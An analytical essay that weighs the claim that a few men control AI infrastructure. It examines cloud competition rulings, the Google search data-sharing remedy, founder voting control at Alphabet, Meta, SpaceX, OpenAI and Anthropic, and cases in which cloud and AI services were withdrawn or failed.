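The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded in July 2025 that competition in the cloud market was not working well (DCD, *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA concluding cloud market investigation*). It had spent almost two years investigating whether customers were stuck, which a large market share does not prove. The CMA had the power to demand internal documents, and Amazon and Microsoft contested its reasoning throughout.

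The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of UK cloud spending, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. Providers charged customers to move their data out. Each had its own technical tools, so a customer who left had to rewrite software. Microsoft also charged more for some of its programs when customers ran them on a rival's cloud.

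Microsoft replied that the cloud market had never been so dynamic, and complained that the CMA's recommendations left out Google, which was growing quickly. Amazon called intervention unwarranted and said it would discourage investment. They had a point about new business, since providers do compete hard for it. The low switching rate could also mean that customers are satisfied. The exit fees and Microsoft's pricing are better evidence of lock-in, because they make leaving expensive whether or not a customer is satisfied.

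The inquiry recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", a legal label for a company with substantial and entrenched power in a digital market. The CMA can apply the label without finding that the company broke the law, and can then set rules for the company's conduct.

On 16 October 2026, the CMA said that Amazon and Microsoft could do more about the remaining barriers to switching, and that it would keep under review whether to open a full cloud investigation, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026). Three years after the inquiry opened, the CMA had not begun the investigation it would need before setting such rules for either company's cloud business.

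The Competition and Markets Authority went further on Microsoft's business software, where its *Proposed decision* (2026) provisionally gave the company strategic market status. A final decision is due by 13 February 2027. The concerns include how Microsoft bundles its programs and whether rivals of Copilot, its AI assistant, can work with them (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*). In an earlier round of comments, 25 organisations supported the designation, and the Open Cloud Coalition put the cost to the public sector at £60 million a year (Adshead, 2026, *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses*). That estimate comes partly from a competitor, since Google belongs to the coalition.

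### Who controls the data

Data differs from chips because two companies can use the same text at once. Whether anyone controls the data depends on where it comes from.

Most of the text that developers use to train models comes from the public web. A page remains available to everyone after OpenAI has copied it, and the non-profit Common Crawl gives away copies of billions of pages. But access is getting harder. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari, Lee and colleagues audited 14,000 websites that supply widely used training collections. They found that in a single year, site owners had completely barred AI companies' crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, from 5% of the text in one large collection and from more than 28% of its most important and actively maintained sources. Crawlers can ignore these restrictions, which are only requests, but companies that copied the pages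 earlier have an advantage over newcomers who respect them.

In a second audit, Longpre and colleagues examined nearly 4,000 public datasets of text, speech and video. They found that since 2019 most of the material had come from web pages, other AI models and platforms such as YouTube. Google owns YouTube and forbids others to download its videos in bulk. The leading developers do not publish full lists of their training data, so audits of public datasets only partly show what their models were trained on.

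Developers also pay for archives, such as those of newspapers and online forums. The cost favours rich companies, but the owner of an archive usually earns more by selling to several of them. Reddit, for example, sold both Google and OpenAI access to its posts in 2024.

Records of what users do are far more exclusive. When someone types a question into a search engine and clicks the third result, only the company running the service sees it. Outsiders cannot collect that information from the web, and privacy law restricts what the company may share. The best evidence of how concentrated such records are comes from the American search case against Google, *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025). The judge found that users entered nine times as many searches on Google as on all its rivals combined. Of 3.7 million different phrases that people searched for on Google or Microsoft's Bing in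 one week, 4.8% appeared only on Bing and 93% appeared only on Google, so Bing had no chance to learn from those.

It is less clear how much these records help an AI model. Mehta found that Google does not use search and click records in the first and largest stage of training its Gemini models. Google had considered doing so but decided the benefit wasn't worth the cost. The records matter more when a chatbot searches the web before answering, as most now do, because it then needs a good search index, a database of web pages. Witnesses said a new company could fairly soon build an index good enough for 80% of questions. The other 20% depend on obscure pages, which Google's huge volume of searches helps it find.

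Chatbots also produce records that only their operators can see. Google estimated in March 2025 that ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day, about 70% of the total for the six services it compared. Google's search records had not kept OpenAI, a newcomer, out of the market, but OpenAI soon had its own exclusive collection of conversations.

Türk's claim about data is therefore strong for user records but fairly weak for the text that models mostly learn from.

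### The search case and its data-sharing order

US law allows a company to have a monopoly but not to keep one by unfair means. In August 2024 a federal court ruled that Google had unfairly kept its monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside search results. Google paid Apple, phone makers and others more than $26 billion in 2021, largely to make its search engine the default. The exclusive contracts covered about half of all US searches. They brought Google more searches and therefore more data about searches, which improved its results and earned it more money for the next contracts.

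Google argued that it had won by being better, that it already had 80% of searches before the period in question, and that nobody had shown Apple would have built a rival. The judge accepted part of this and called Google's search engine the best in the industry. He found that both the contracts and lawful success had contributed significantly to the monopoly. He therefore refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he thought a sale would be "incredibly messy and highly risky". He also let Google keep paying for default placement, partly because smaller browser makers depend on the money and investors were already putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI products that might challenge search.

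Instead, he banned exclusive contracts for six years and ordered Google to share some of its data. Google must sell approved competitors, at cost, a single snapshot of its index with the addresses of pages, the dates it last visited them and their spam scores. The competitors must fetch the pages themselves. They also get some of Google's records of searches and clicks, and can buy its search results while they build their own systems.

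AI companies can also apply. In its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Columbia named OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo as companies that should easily qualify. An applicant must meet security standards, pose no risk to national security and show every year that it still plans to compete. A company that qualifies can use the shared data to improve a chatbot, but it cannot train models on the search results it buys from Google.

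Google objected that forced sharing would weaken its reason to innovate and endanger users' privacy. To address these concerns, the court excluded data that mostly reflects Google's engineering and barred competitors from selling or passing on what they receive without permission. Google also argues that it could never take the data back if it won on appeal, according to MediaPost's *Google Presses Judge To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*. This is its best argument for a delay. The judge denied the delay in May 2026 because the sharing was still months away, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). He left Google free to ask again.

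Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the verdict, while the states want it to ban Google's payments for default status as well. The states argue that Google can otherwise use the proceeds of its past misconduct to buy future defaults, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. In October they were still arguing in the lower court about how to carry out the order.

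Critics think the remedy is too weak. A second judge found that Google had illegally kept a monopoly in advertising technology, and in September 2026 she too declined to break up the company. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) complains that both judges left Google its "dangerous competitive weapons". He works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs against Google in both cases. *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, published by Tech Policy Press, is more hopeful. It argues that data sharing could help competitors even if Google remains dominant, as long as the technical committee overseeing it has enough staff and money. Nobody can settle this yet because the data-sharing order, the part of the remedy that matters most for AI, has no results to judge, although the government sued in 2020.

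### Why competing models share the same suppliers

Mehta described search as frozen for a decade, but in the same ruling he called generative AI "highly competitive", with many new entrants, plenty of capital and a constantly changing lead. One company can still have most of the users in such a market, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, but it has to keep improving its product to retain them.

The price of using an AI model of a given quality has fallen steeply. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* compared the prices of models that did about as well as GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on a standard test of knowledge. A million tokens (words or parts of words) cost $20 in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. Better chips and methods explain much of the drop, but a developer without competitors could have kept more of the savings. The newest models cost far more than 7 cents per million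 tokens, and they often use many more tokens for a difficult task, so a customer's bill can rise while the price per token falls.

Open-weight models put further pressure on prices. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the model, so anyone with suitable chips can run it without asking permission. The best open models are mostly Chinese and trail the best closed models by some months. A closed developer can therefore charge a high price for its latest abilities only briefly, and a customer it cuts off can switch to a slightly less advanced open model. This is evidence against the idea that a few companies control access to AI, but it is weaker for the most advanced abilities, where a few months can matter a great deal. The supply of open models also depends on their developers continuing to publish them.

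All this competition can exist alongside concentrated suppliers because the barriers to entry are so different. A new developer with enough money can hire experienced researchers, build on published methods, rent chips and have a competitive model within a year or two. A competitor to TSMC needs years of practice at making chips with few defects, and factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. Businesses can also often switch models by changing a few lines of code, whereas moving their data and software to a different cloud may take months.

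More competition between models can strengthen the suppliers, since every new developer needs chips. TSMC raised its prices while the price of a given quality of AI output was falling steeply. Open-weight models don't change this much, because most businesses that use a large one will rent the computing power to run it. A company that drops OpenAI for a free Chinese model may keep paying Microsoft for the servers, which contain Nvidia chips that TSMC made on ASML's machines.

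The market records support Türk on infrastructure, but they show control divided among several companies rather than held by a single group. ASML, TSMC, Nvidia and the cloud companies each dominate a different step, and each needs the others as suppliers or customers, which limits what any of them can do alone. This dependence gives the public no say, and it helps customers little if all leading AI chips come from the same factories.

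## Company filings on how few people are in control

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who can appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Anyone who holds more than half of the votes can therefore choose the whole board and, through it, the chief executive. Companies that sell shares to the American public must disclose who holds the votes, first in a prospectus when they list on a stock exchange and then in a yearly proxy statement, which shareholders receive before the annual meeting. These documents are the best evidence on whether Türk's "handful of men" is literally true.

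### How 13% of the shares can carry 60% of the votes

A company with dual-class shares sells shares with one vote each to the public, while its founders keep shares with more votes, usually ten. If a founder owns 13 of such a company's 100 shares, with ten votes each, and the public owns the other 87, the founder has 130 of the 217 votes, or 60%. Owning only ten of the 100 shares would still give the founder a majority, with 100 of 190 votes, but owning nine would not, with 90 of 181.

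The example is close to Meta's real figures. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13.4% of the company and has about 60.6% of the votes (Gerut, 2026, *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*).

Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, according to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Defenders of dual-class shares usually argue that founders can plan for the long term if impatient investors cannot remove them. Ritter's data give this some support. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with dual-class shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of the most promising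 companies are also best placed to demand extra votes, so the structure may not have caused the better results.

| Company | Largest holder of votes | Share of votes | Chief executive | Who can dismiss the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | Larry Page, followed by Sergey Brin | 27.4% and 25.3% | Sundar Pichai | The board, which Page and Brin can elect if they agree |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 60.6% | Mark Zuckerberg | The board, which Zuckerberg can elect alone |
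| SpaceX (including xAI) | Elon Musk | 85.1% before listing | Elon Musk | Holders of the ten-vote shares, of which Musk has 93.6% |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Right to appoint and remove every director | Sam Altman | The board, which the Foundation appoints |
| Anthropic | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | Dario Amodei | The board, four of whose seven members a trust can choose |

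### Founders with a majority of the votes

Google's founders, Page and Brin, no longer run the company, but together they can decide who does. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) puts their combined share of the votes at 52.7%. They own only about 11% of the voting shares, and even less of the whole company, since Alphabet also has non-voting shares. The asset manager BlackRock holds 6.1% of Alphabet's one-vote shares, which gives it 2.5% of the votes.

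Page and Brin together hold a majority of Alphabet's votes, though neither has one alone, so the other shareholders cannot outvote them when they agree. If they voted against each other, Page would need almost half of the remaining votes to win, and the other shareholders could decide the outcome. Every director stands for election each year, and shareholders can remove a director without giving a reason. Because Page and Brin hold most of the votes, these rules mainly make it easier for them, rather than outside investors, to change the board. In 2026 the board advised shareholders to reject all ten proposals from other shareholders, and none passed.

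Pichai has less than 1% of the votes at Alphabet, so the founders could replace him. Zuckerberg is both Meta's chief executive and its controlling shareholder. He can elect every director, and in October 2026 he arranged to keep that power even if he sells some of his stake.

Zuckerberg loses voting power when he sells ten-vote shares, which then turn into one-vote shares, and when Meta issues new one-vote shares to pay staff or raise money. For years Meta made up for this by buying back one-vote shares, which helped lift his voting power from 53.7% in 2013 to 60.6%. But buybacks use cash that Meta now wants for AI data centres, and it had bought back no shares for four straight quarters. Zuckerberg also faced a possible bill for billions of dollars from a wealth tax that Californians were due to vote on in November.

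Meta's solution was a new "Class C" share with no votes. Every shareholder will receive one for each share they already hold, and Meta can issue more of them without affecting anyone's voting power. Zuckerberg may sell a fifth of his new shares at once, but he may sell the rest only if he also sells or converts an equal number of voting shares. Selling that fifth would reduce his stake in the company from 13.4% to about 12.1% but leave him with as many votes as before. Even without the new shares, Meta could have raised about $700 billion by selling ordinary shares before he lost his majority, according to Gerut.

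Seven companies that hold shares for Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, had 56.1% of the votes and approved the change by signing a document, according to Meta's *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026). The other shareholders had no say and were notified after the decision had been made. Some of them sued within a week to block the plan, as reported in Dina's *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (2026). Unless they succeed, the plan will take effect on 19 January 2027.

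Musk has even more control at SpaceX. When the company filed to go public in May 2026, he held 12.3% of the one-vote shares and 93.6% of the ten-vote shares, which gave him 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive (2026). SpaceX had by then merged with xAI, as Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) notes, so the same votes control one of the leading frontier developers. According to SpaceX's amended prospectus, the *S-1/A*, holders of the ten-vote shares elect a majority of the board by themselves and all shareholders together elect the rest, so Musk can fill every seat.

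He also has protection that Zuckerberg lacks. Only a vote of the ten-vote shares can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. Lucian Bebchuk, who studies corporate governance at Harvard Law School, told Reuters reporters Wang and Binnie that this "is not common", because boards usually decide whether to dismiss a chief executive and controlling shareholders rely on their power to replace the board. In a crisis, SpaceX's directors could not dismiss Musk, whereas Meta's could dismiss Zuckerberg and leave him to replace them afterwards, which might at least cause a delay and a public argument.

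### Companies with one vote per share

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia are more conventional. Each gives every ordinary share one vote, and none has a shareholder with close to half the votes. Their chief executives need to keep the support of a board that shareholders could vote out.

Shareholders seldom use that power against a successful company. Millions of people own these companies through pension and index funds, and the fund managers usually vote on their behalf. A chief executive can therefore run a company with little interference for years without owning many of its shares. Unlike at Meta, however, no single person could stop investors from acting if they lost confidence in the chief executive.

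Oracle falls between the two types. It also has one vote per share, but its co-founder Larry Ellison owns by far the largest block of shares. He owns less than half of the shares, so the other shareholders could outvote him if a large majority of them agreed.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI has no majority shareholder. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the shares and can appoint and remove every director, a right OpenAI confirmed in an agreement with California's attorney general (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

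The agreement also gives the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee the power to order changes to safety procedures and to stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Under OpenAI's ordinary process, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, and that decision stands unless the committee chooses to step in.

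Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business they supervise. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such people "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has tried to reduce the problem. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the business's board meetings but has no vote.

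The directors of OpenAI's non-profit Foundation have final control of the company. They are a small group who can dismiss Altman through the board they appoint. This structure takes final control away from investors, since a non-profit has no shareholders who can vote its directors out, but it does not give that control to the public.

### Anthropic's trust and its stock market listing

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, divides control between a trust and its founders. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form lets directors put the public interest ahead of profit but does not make them answer to the public if they don't. The company created the trust to fill this gap. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and hold a special share that lets them elect some of its directors. Under the original design, described in Harvard Law School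 Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), they began with one of five seats, rising in stages to three. By late 2026 they had the right to fill four of seven seats.

The trust's right to fill four seats on Anthropic's board did not give it control while one of them was empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), reports that in early October the trust had filled only three, with the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, the former White House official Chris Liddell and the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Investors with preferred shares, a class that carried separate rights, had elected Yasmin Razavi. With three directors on each side, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, had the deciding vote in a tie.

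Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, the day of Türk's speech. The trust kept its right to choose a majority of the board after the listing, but the founders gained much more power over other matters. Just before the listing, Anthropic was to issue a single "Class F" share to a company owned by seven co-founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. The preferred investors thus lost their separate board seat, and the founders control the vote that replaced it.

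The public can buy shares with one vote each, but according to the filing, these shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote. Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing capacity, hold mainly non-voting shares.

The seven founders together own about a tenth of Anthropic, based on two figures from the filing that Lichtenberg reports. Each founder has about 240 million shares, and a company fund's 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the total. The gap between ownership and votes is therefore about as wide as at Meta. It could become much wider, because each founder has pledged to give away 80% of those shares and the special share would still carry 50.1% of the votes.

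But no founder can use the special share alone. If most of the seven cannot agree, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share also disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Reuters reported in *Who controls powerful AI?*, published by KSL, that Anthropic will then divide its board into three groups that serve three-year terms. An investor would have to win elections in more than one year to take over the board, so the founders' departure would not turn Anthropic into a conventional company. Ben Mann, whom Anthropic also calls a co-founder, is not among the seven, Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*.

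The trust's future independence is uncertain. The founders helped select the first trustees, and the trustees now choose their own successors. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He had also found no explicit requirement that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. The agreement that governs the trust is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether, as loops presumes, it lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. The trust's majority makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so the company does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. It has put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

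### Whether the few are men

All five chief executives in the table are men, as are the four founders who control Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX. Oracle's chief executive was a woman, Safra Catz, until September 2025, when two men succeeded her.

Women are a minority on the boards too, making up six of the 28 directors and nominees across the three companies. Frances Arnold and Robin Washington are two of the ten people Alphabet nominated as directors in 2026. Boardroom Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc (META) 2026 Annual Meeting* lists Meta's twelve nominees, including Peggy Alford and Nancy Killefer. Daniela Amodei and Razavi were two of Anthropic's six directors in October. Women also hold senior posts below the chief executive. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, and its president, Ruth Porat, are among the five executives whose pay it reports in detail, though neither has a significant number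 of votes.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is the clearest exception to Türk's phrase. She chairs the company's board and belongs to the group that holds the founders' special share. The four trustees in October were all men: the health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat was vacant.

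"Men" is therefore a fair description of nearly everyone with decisive power in these companies. But their gender adds little to Türk's argument about accountability, since a woman with 60% of Meta's votes would be just as hard to remove as Zuckerberg. It is more relevant to his February warning about unconscious bias in AI.

### What restrains people who have the votes

A shareholder with a majority of votes still faces limits. Directors have legal duties to the company, lenders and investors can withhold money, staff can leave, customers can switch, and governments can pass laws that bind every shareholder. The objection to Türk's picture is that these pressures together leave even Zuckerberg with much less power than one would expect from his 60.6% of the votes.

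The negotiations over Meta's new shares offer some support for this. Zuckerberg had the votes to change the company's charter, but a change that benefited him personally was open to challenge in court, so Meta had a committee of independent directors review it. The talks lasted months and were contentious at times, according to Gerut. The committee's members discussed resigning. The deal restricts Zuckerberg's sale of four-fifths of his new shares and depends on his staying for eight years, Barrett (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg strikes deal with Meta’s board to stay in California*. The committee did not simply give him what he wanted, even though one of the directors, Tony Xu, is a personal friend of his.

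But these concessions concern how Zuckerberg may turn shares into cash. He still controls the board, and they put no limit on what Meta builds. Meta's need for money did not weaken him much either. The company plans to offer new investors shares without votes, and those who dislike the terms can only decline to buy. It might have had to offer them some influence, since it spent $2.1 billion more than it took in during the third quarter of 2026.

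OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is the best evidence against relying on boards. The directors dismissed Altman as chief executive on 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to do so, and he had no block of votes to stop them. Most of the staff revolted, investors pressed hard for his return, and four days later he was reinstated. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

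Staff and investors had power in that case, as the objection to Türk predicts, and they used it to bring back a chief executive whom the responsible body had just removed. The episode shows that a chief executive can be very hard to remove even without a majority stake. Staff whose shares depend on the company's success have a strong reason to side with the person they credit for it, and the same could happen at Anthropic or Microsoft. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal, so the episode does not show what would happen if directors tried to stop a dangerous model.

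### Which companies fit the phrase

Türk's words are literally accurate for Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, where four men have enough votes to choose the boards. Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta alone owned more than a third of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. On the strictest reading, Page, Brin and Zuckerberg therefore control "much of" the world's AI computing power, though Page and Brin control Alphabet only while they agree with each other.

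Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle own roughly another third. At Amazon and Microsoft, as at Nvidia, "a handful of men" refers loosely to powerful managers and directors whom shareholders could remove. The phrase is closer to the truth at Oracle because of Ellison's large holding. At OpenAI, it describes Altman's influence better than his legal position, which depends on a board that the Foundation can replace. Anthropic does have a handful of people in control, seven founders and up to five trustees, but one of the most powerful is a woman, and neither group can run the company without the other.

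## Cases in which services were withdrawn or failed

Votes and board seats matter to outsiders partly because a company's leaders can use them to stop serving a customer. Türk has warned of an extreme case, in which whole populations could one day lose communication, clean water, heating and financial services "at the click of a button" (Puri, 2026, *UN Chief Warns AI Could Cut Entire Populations Off From Water, Heating*).

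### The prosecutor's email account

On 6 February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and other grave crimes. A few months earlier the court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Trump's order barred American companies from providing services to Khan. On 15 May the Associated Press reported in *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (Quell, 2025) that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address, according to court staff, and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. He had also lost the use of his bank accounts in Britain.

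Microsoft has given several accounts of what happened. Its president, Brad Smith, said that its measures had "in no way included the termination of services to the ICC", according to Heise's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. His denial covered the court but not Khan, who lost his account while the court kept its services, according to Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*. Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported in the New York Times that Microsoft had suspended the account in consultation with the court and had since changed its policy.

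In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, went further and told British MPs that the court had made the decision. According to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Martin Wrigley, an MP, countered that Khan had no reason to give up his own account and that Microsoft had been obliged to follow the sanction. Milward replied, "We did", but added that the court can switch its own users on and off, just as Parliament's IT service can. Microsoft later apologised to the committee and asked it to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, a summary of a report in The Register. It is still unclear who disconnected Khan.

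Whether Microsoft or the court disconnected the account matters less for Türk's argument than one might expect, because either would have been responding to Trump's order. There is no sign that anyone at Microsoft wanted the disconnection. Türk's picture of a few men in control leaves out that the owners of the infrastructure are themselves subject to a government, which can use their reach for its own purposes.

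Milward's defence was that a company "willingly cutting off" its customers would not stay in business for long, and that Microsoft had promised to defend its government customers in American courts. The commercial argument is a good one against the whims of an owner, but much weaker against a legal order, when the company has little choice. Charlie Maynard, another MP on the committee, told Milward that the US government could put more pressure on Microsoft than anyone else could.

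### The court's attempt to become independent

After US sanctions, the International Criminal Court decided in 2025 to replace Microsoft's programs with openDesk, a package of open-source office software, according to Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions*. It had stopped using Microsoft software by 25 September 2026, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026).

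Buying from European companies did not solve the problem. That same month ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, also stopped working for the court because it feared American sanctions, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026). The European Union has a "blocking statute" that can forbid European companies from complying with foreign sanctions, but the Dutch foreign minister has called using it the "nuclear option".

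On 9 October 2026 the United States extended its sanctions to the entire court. Quell (2026) reported in *‘Piece by piece’* that Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke of "crippling its ability to operate against us" and that American companies got six months to end their business with the court. The court called the sanctions an assault on the rule of law, and eight American allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan, objected in a joint statement.

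The ban had an exemption. On the same day, the US Treasury issued a licence with no end date that lets American IT companies keep supplying and maintaining the court's business software. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant found the licence, according to *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), a summary of its report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A State Department spokesperson told de Volkskrant that sanctions often include exemptions that serve American economic interests and national security. The court, which has investigated Americans, therefore depends on the US government's permission to keep buying American software.

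The court is still working. EenVandaag's *Internationaal Strafhof staat onder zware Amerikaanse druk, maar zet door* (2026) reports that in late November the sanctions were hurting it financially and digitally, and that its tasks sometimes felt impossible. But the trial of the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte was due to start on 30 November. The 20 months between the first sanctions on Khan and the sanctions on the whole institution gave the court time to change its software, which a water company would not have if it lost its control software overnight.

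### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft's other well-known withdrawal was its own decision. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. In May, Microsoft (2025) had said that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence to date that anyone had used its cloud and AI technology to target or harm people in Gaza. After The Guardian's report, Microsoft opened a second review.

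On 25 September Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told employees that Microsoft had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit in Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's standard terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft promises customers that it won't open their files, so the reviewers read its own financial records, emails and internal documents instead. They found evidence for parts of The Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

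The ministry had a chance to show that it had kept to the terms, but Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says that the findings did not change. It also says that, according to press reports, the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. Microsoft still sells software, cloud services and AI translation to the ministry. The company has tightened its checks on national security contracts and given employees an anonymous way to report misuse.

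This case complicates Türk's argument, because Microsoft used its power over a customer to protect other people's privacy. What it did is close to the human rights due diligence that Türk asks of companies. A law requiring cloud companies to serve every customer would have protected Khan's email, but it would also have protected the storage of the intercepted calls. The power to withdraw a service is hard to condemn in itself, and the better objection is to how companies decide to use it.

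On that point Türk's complaint holds up fairly well. Microsoft, with a law firm it had chosen, investigated the matter, judged it and carried out the penalty. The people whose calls the unit had recorded had no formal part in the process. "Microsoft is not a government or a country", Smith wrote, and like every company it decides what to offer its customers. That is true in law, but few companies have to make decisions like these. In the weeks after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, Microsoft also gave the Israeli government emergency help in finding hostages. It approved some requests and refused others, weighing the hostages' lives against the privacy of people in Gaza.

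Still, Microsoft made the decision under some outside pressure. Journalists uncovered the practice after the company's first review had missed it, and employees had been raising concerns for months. These were real checks, but they depended on leaks. The practical effect is also uncertain. If the ministry did move its recordings to a competitor, the withdrawal delayed and inconvenienced it but may have done little for anyone's privacy.

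### Anthropic's rule on Chinese ownership

AI developers can also refuse customers, sometimes whole categories of them. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries where it does not sell its models. The main target was China. Anthropic already refused customers there, but Chinese groups could get access through subsidiaries in other countries, such as Singapore.

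Anthropic cited national security, arguing that Chinese law can force companies to share data with the intelligence services, and that those companies might use its models to help China's military or train competing models. American law did not require the new rule. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that it would cost the company sales in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

Microsoft had acted on evidence about what one customer was doing, whereas Anthropic's rule depends on who owns a customer. A Chinese-owned software firm in Singapore therefore loses access however harmless its work is. Whether such exclusions are justified depends on how likely military use is and how much the rule would hinder it, and outsiders have little evidence on either. The harm to the excluded companies is easier to judge and was probably modest, since they could turn to Chinese open-weight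 models. A company shut out of every advanced model would be much worse off.

### Two failures of Amazon's cloud

On 20 October 2025 a large part of the internet stopped working properly because of a fault in Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia. According to Amazon, two automated programs were updating the same address records for DynamoDB, one of its databases, and a rare clash between them left the database with no address, so other programs could no longer find it. Engineers restored the address by hand in under three hours, but the failure had by then disrupted the system that starts new servers, and full recovery took about 15 hours.

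Ookla, the company behind the outage tracker Downdetector, counted more than 17 million reports from users in over 60 countries about the services of more than 3,500 companies. The total is not the number of people affected, because one customer may send several reports and most send none. The services that failed included Snapchat, Roblox and the messaging app Signal, as well as some that people need more urgently, such as the websites and apps of Lloyds Bank and the British tax authority. Amazon apologised and switched off the faulty automation worldwide until it could repair it.

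A bug in a database in Virginia caused trouble for a British bank's customers. Many companies had believed they were safe because they used data centres in other regions, but some of the functions they relied on ran only in Virginia. Because a few companies take two-thirds of cloud spending, one bug can affect thousands of organisations that have nothing else in common. However, a large cloud company is probably better at preventing and repairing faults than most of its customers would be on their own, so spreading the same services over many small providers might cause more outages in total, though smaller ones.

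In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones struck two of Amazon's cloud data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a third site in Bahrain. Amazon divides each cloud region into several zones so that customers' services can keep running if one fails. The strikes badly impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to other parts of the world. Banks and payment companies in the Gulf reported disruption.

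The Gulf strikes cut off fewer people than the October 2025 outage, but they set a more serious precedent because a burnt and flooded building takes far longer to replace than the hours engineers need to correct a faulty address record. The strikes also give Türk's phrase "in the wrong hands" a wider meaning, since an enemy can shut down a system without taking control of it. This is easier when a country's banks run their systems from a few large data centres.

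### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

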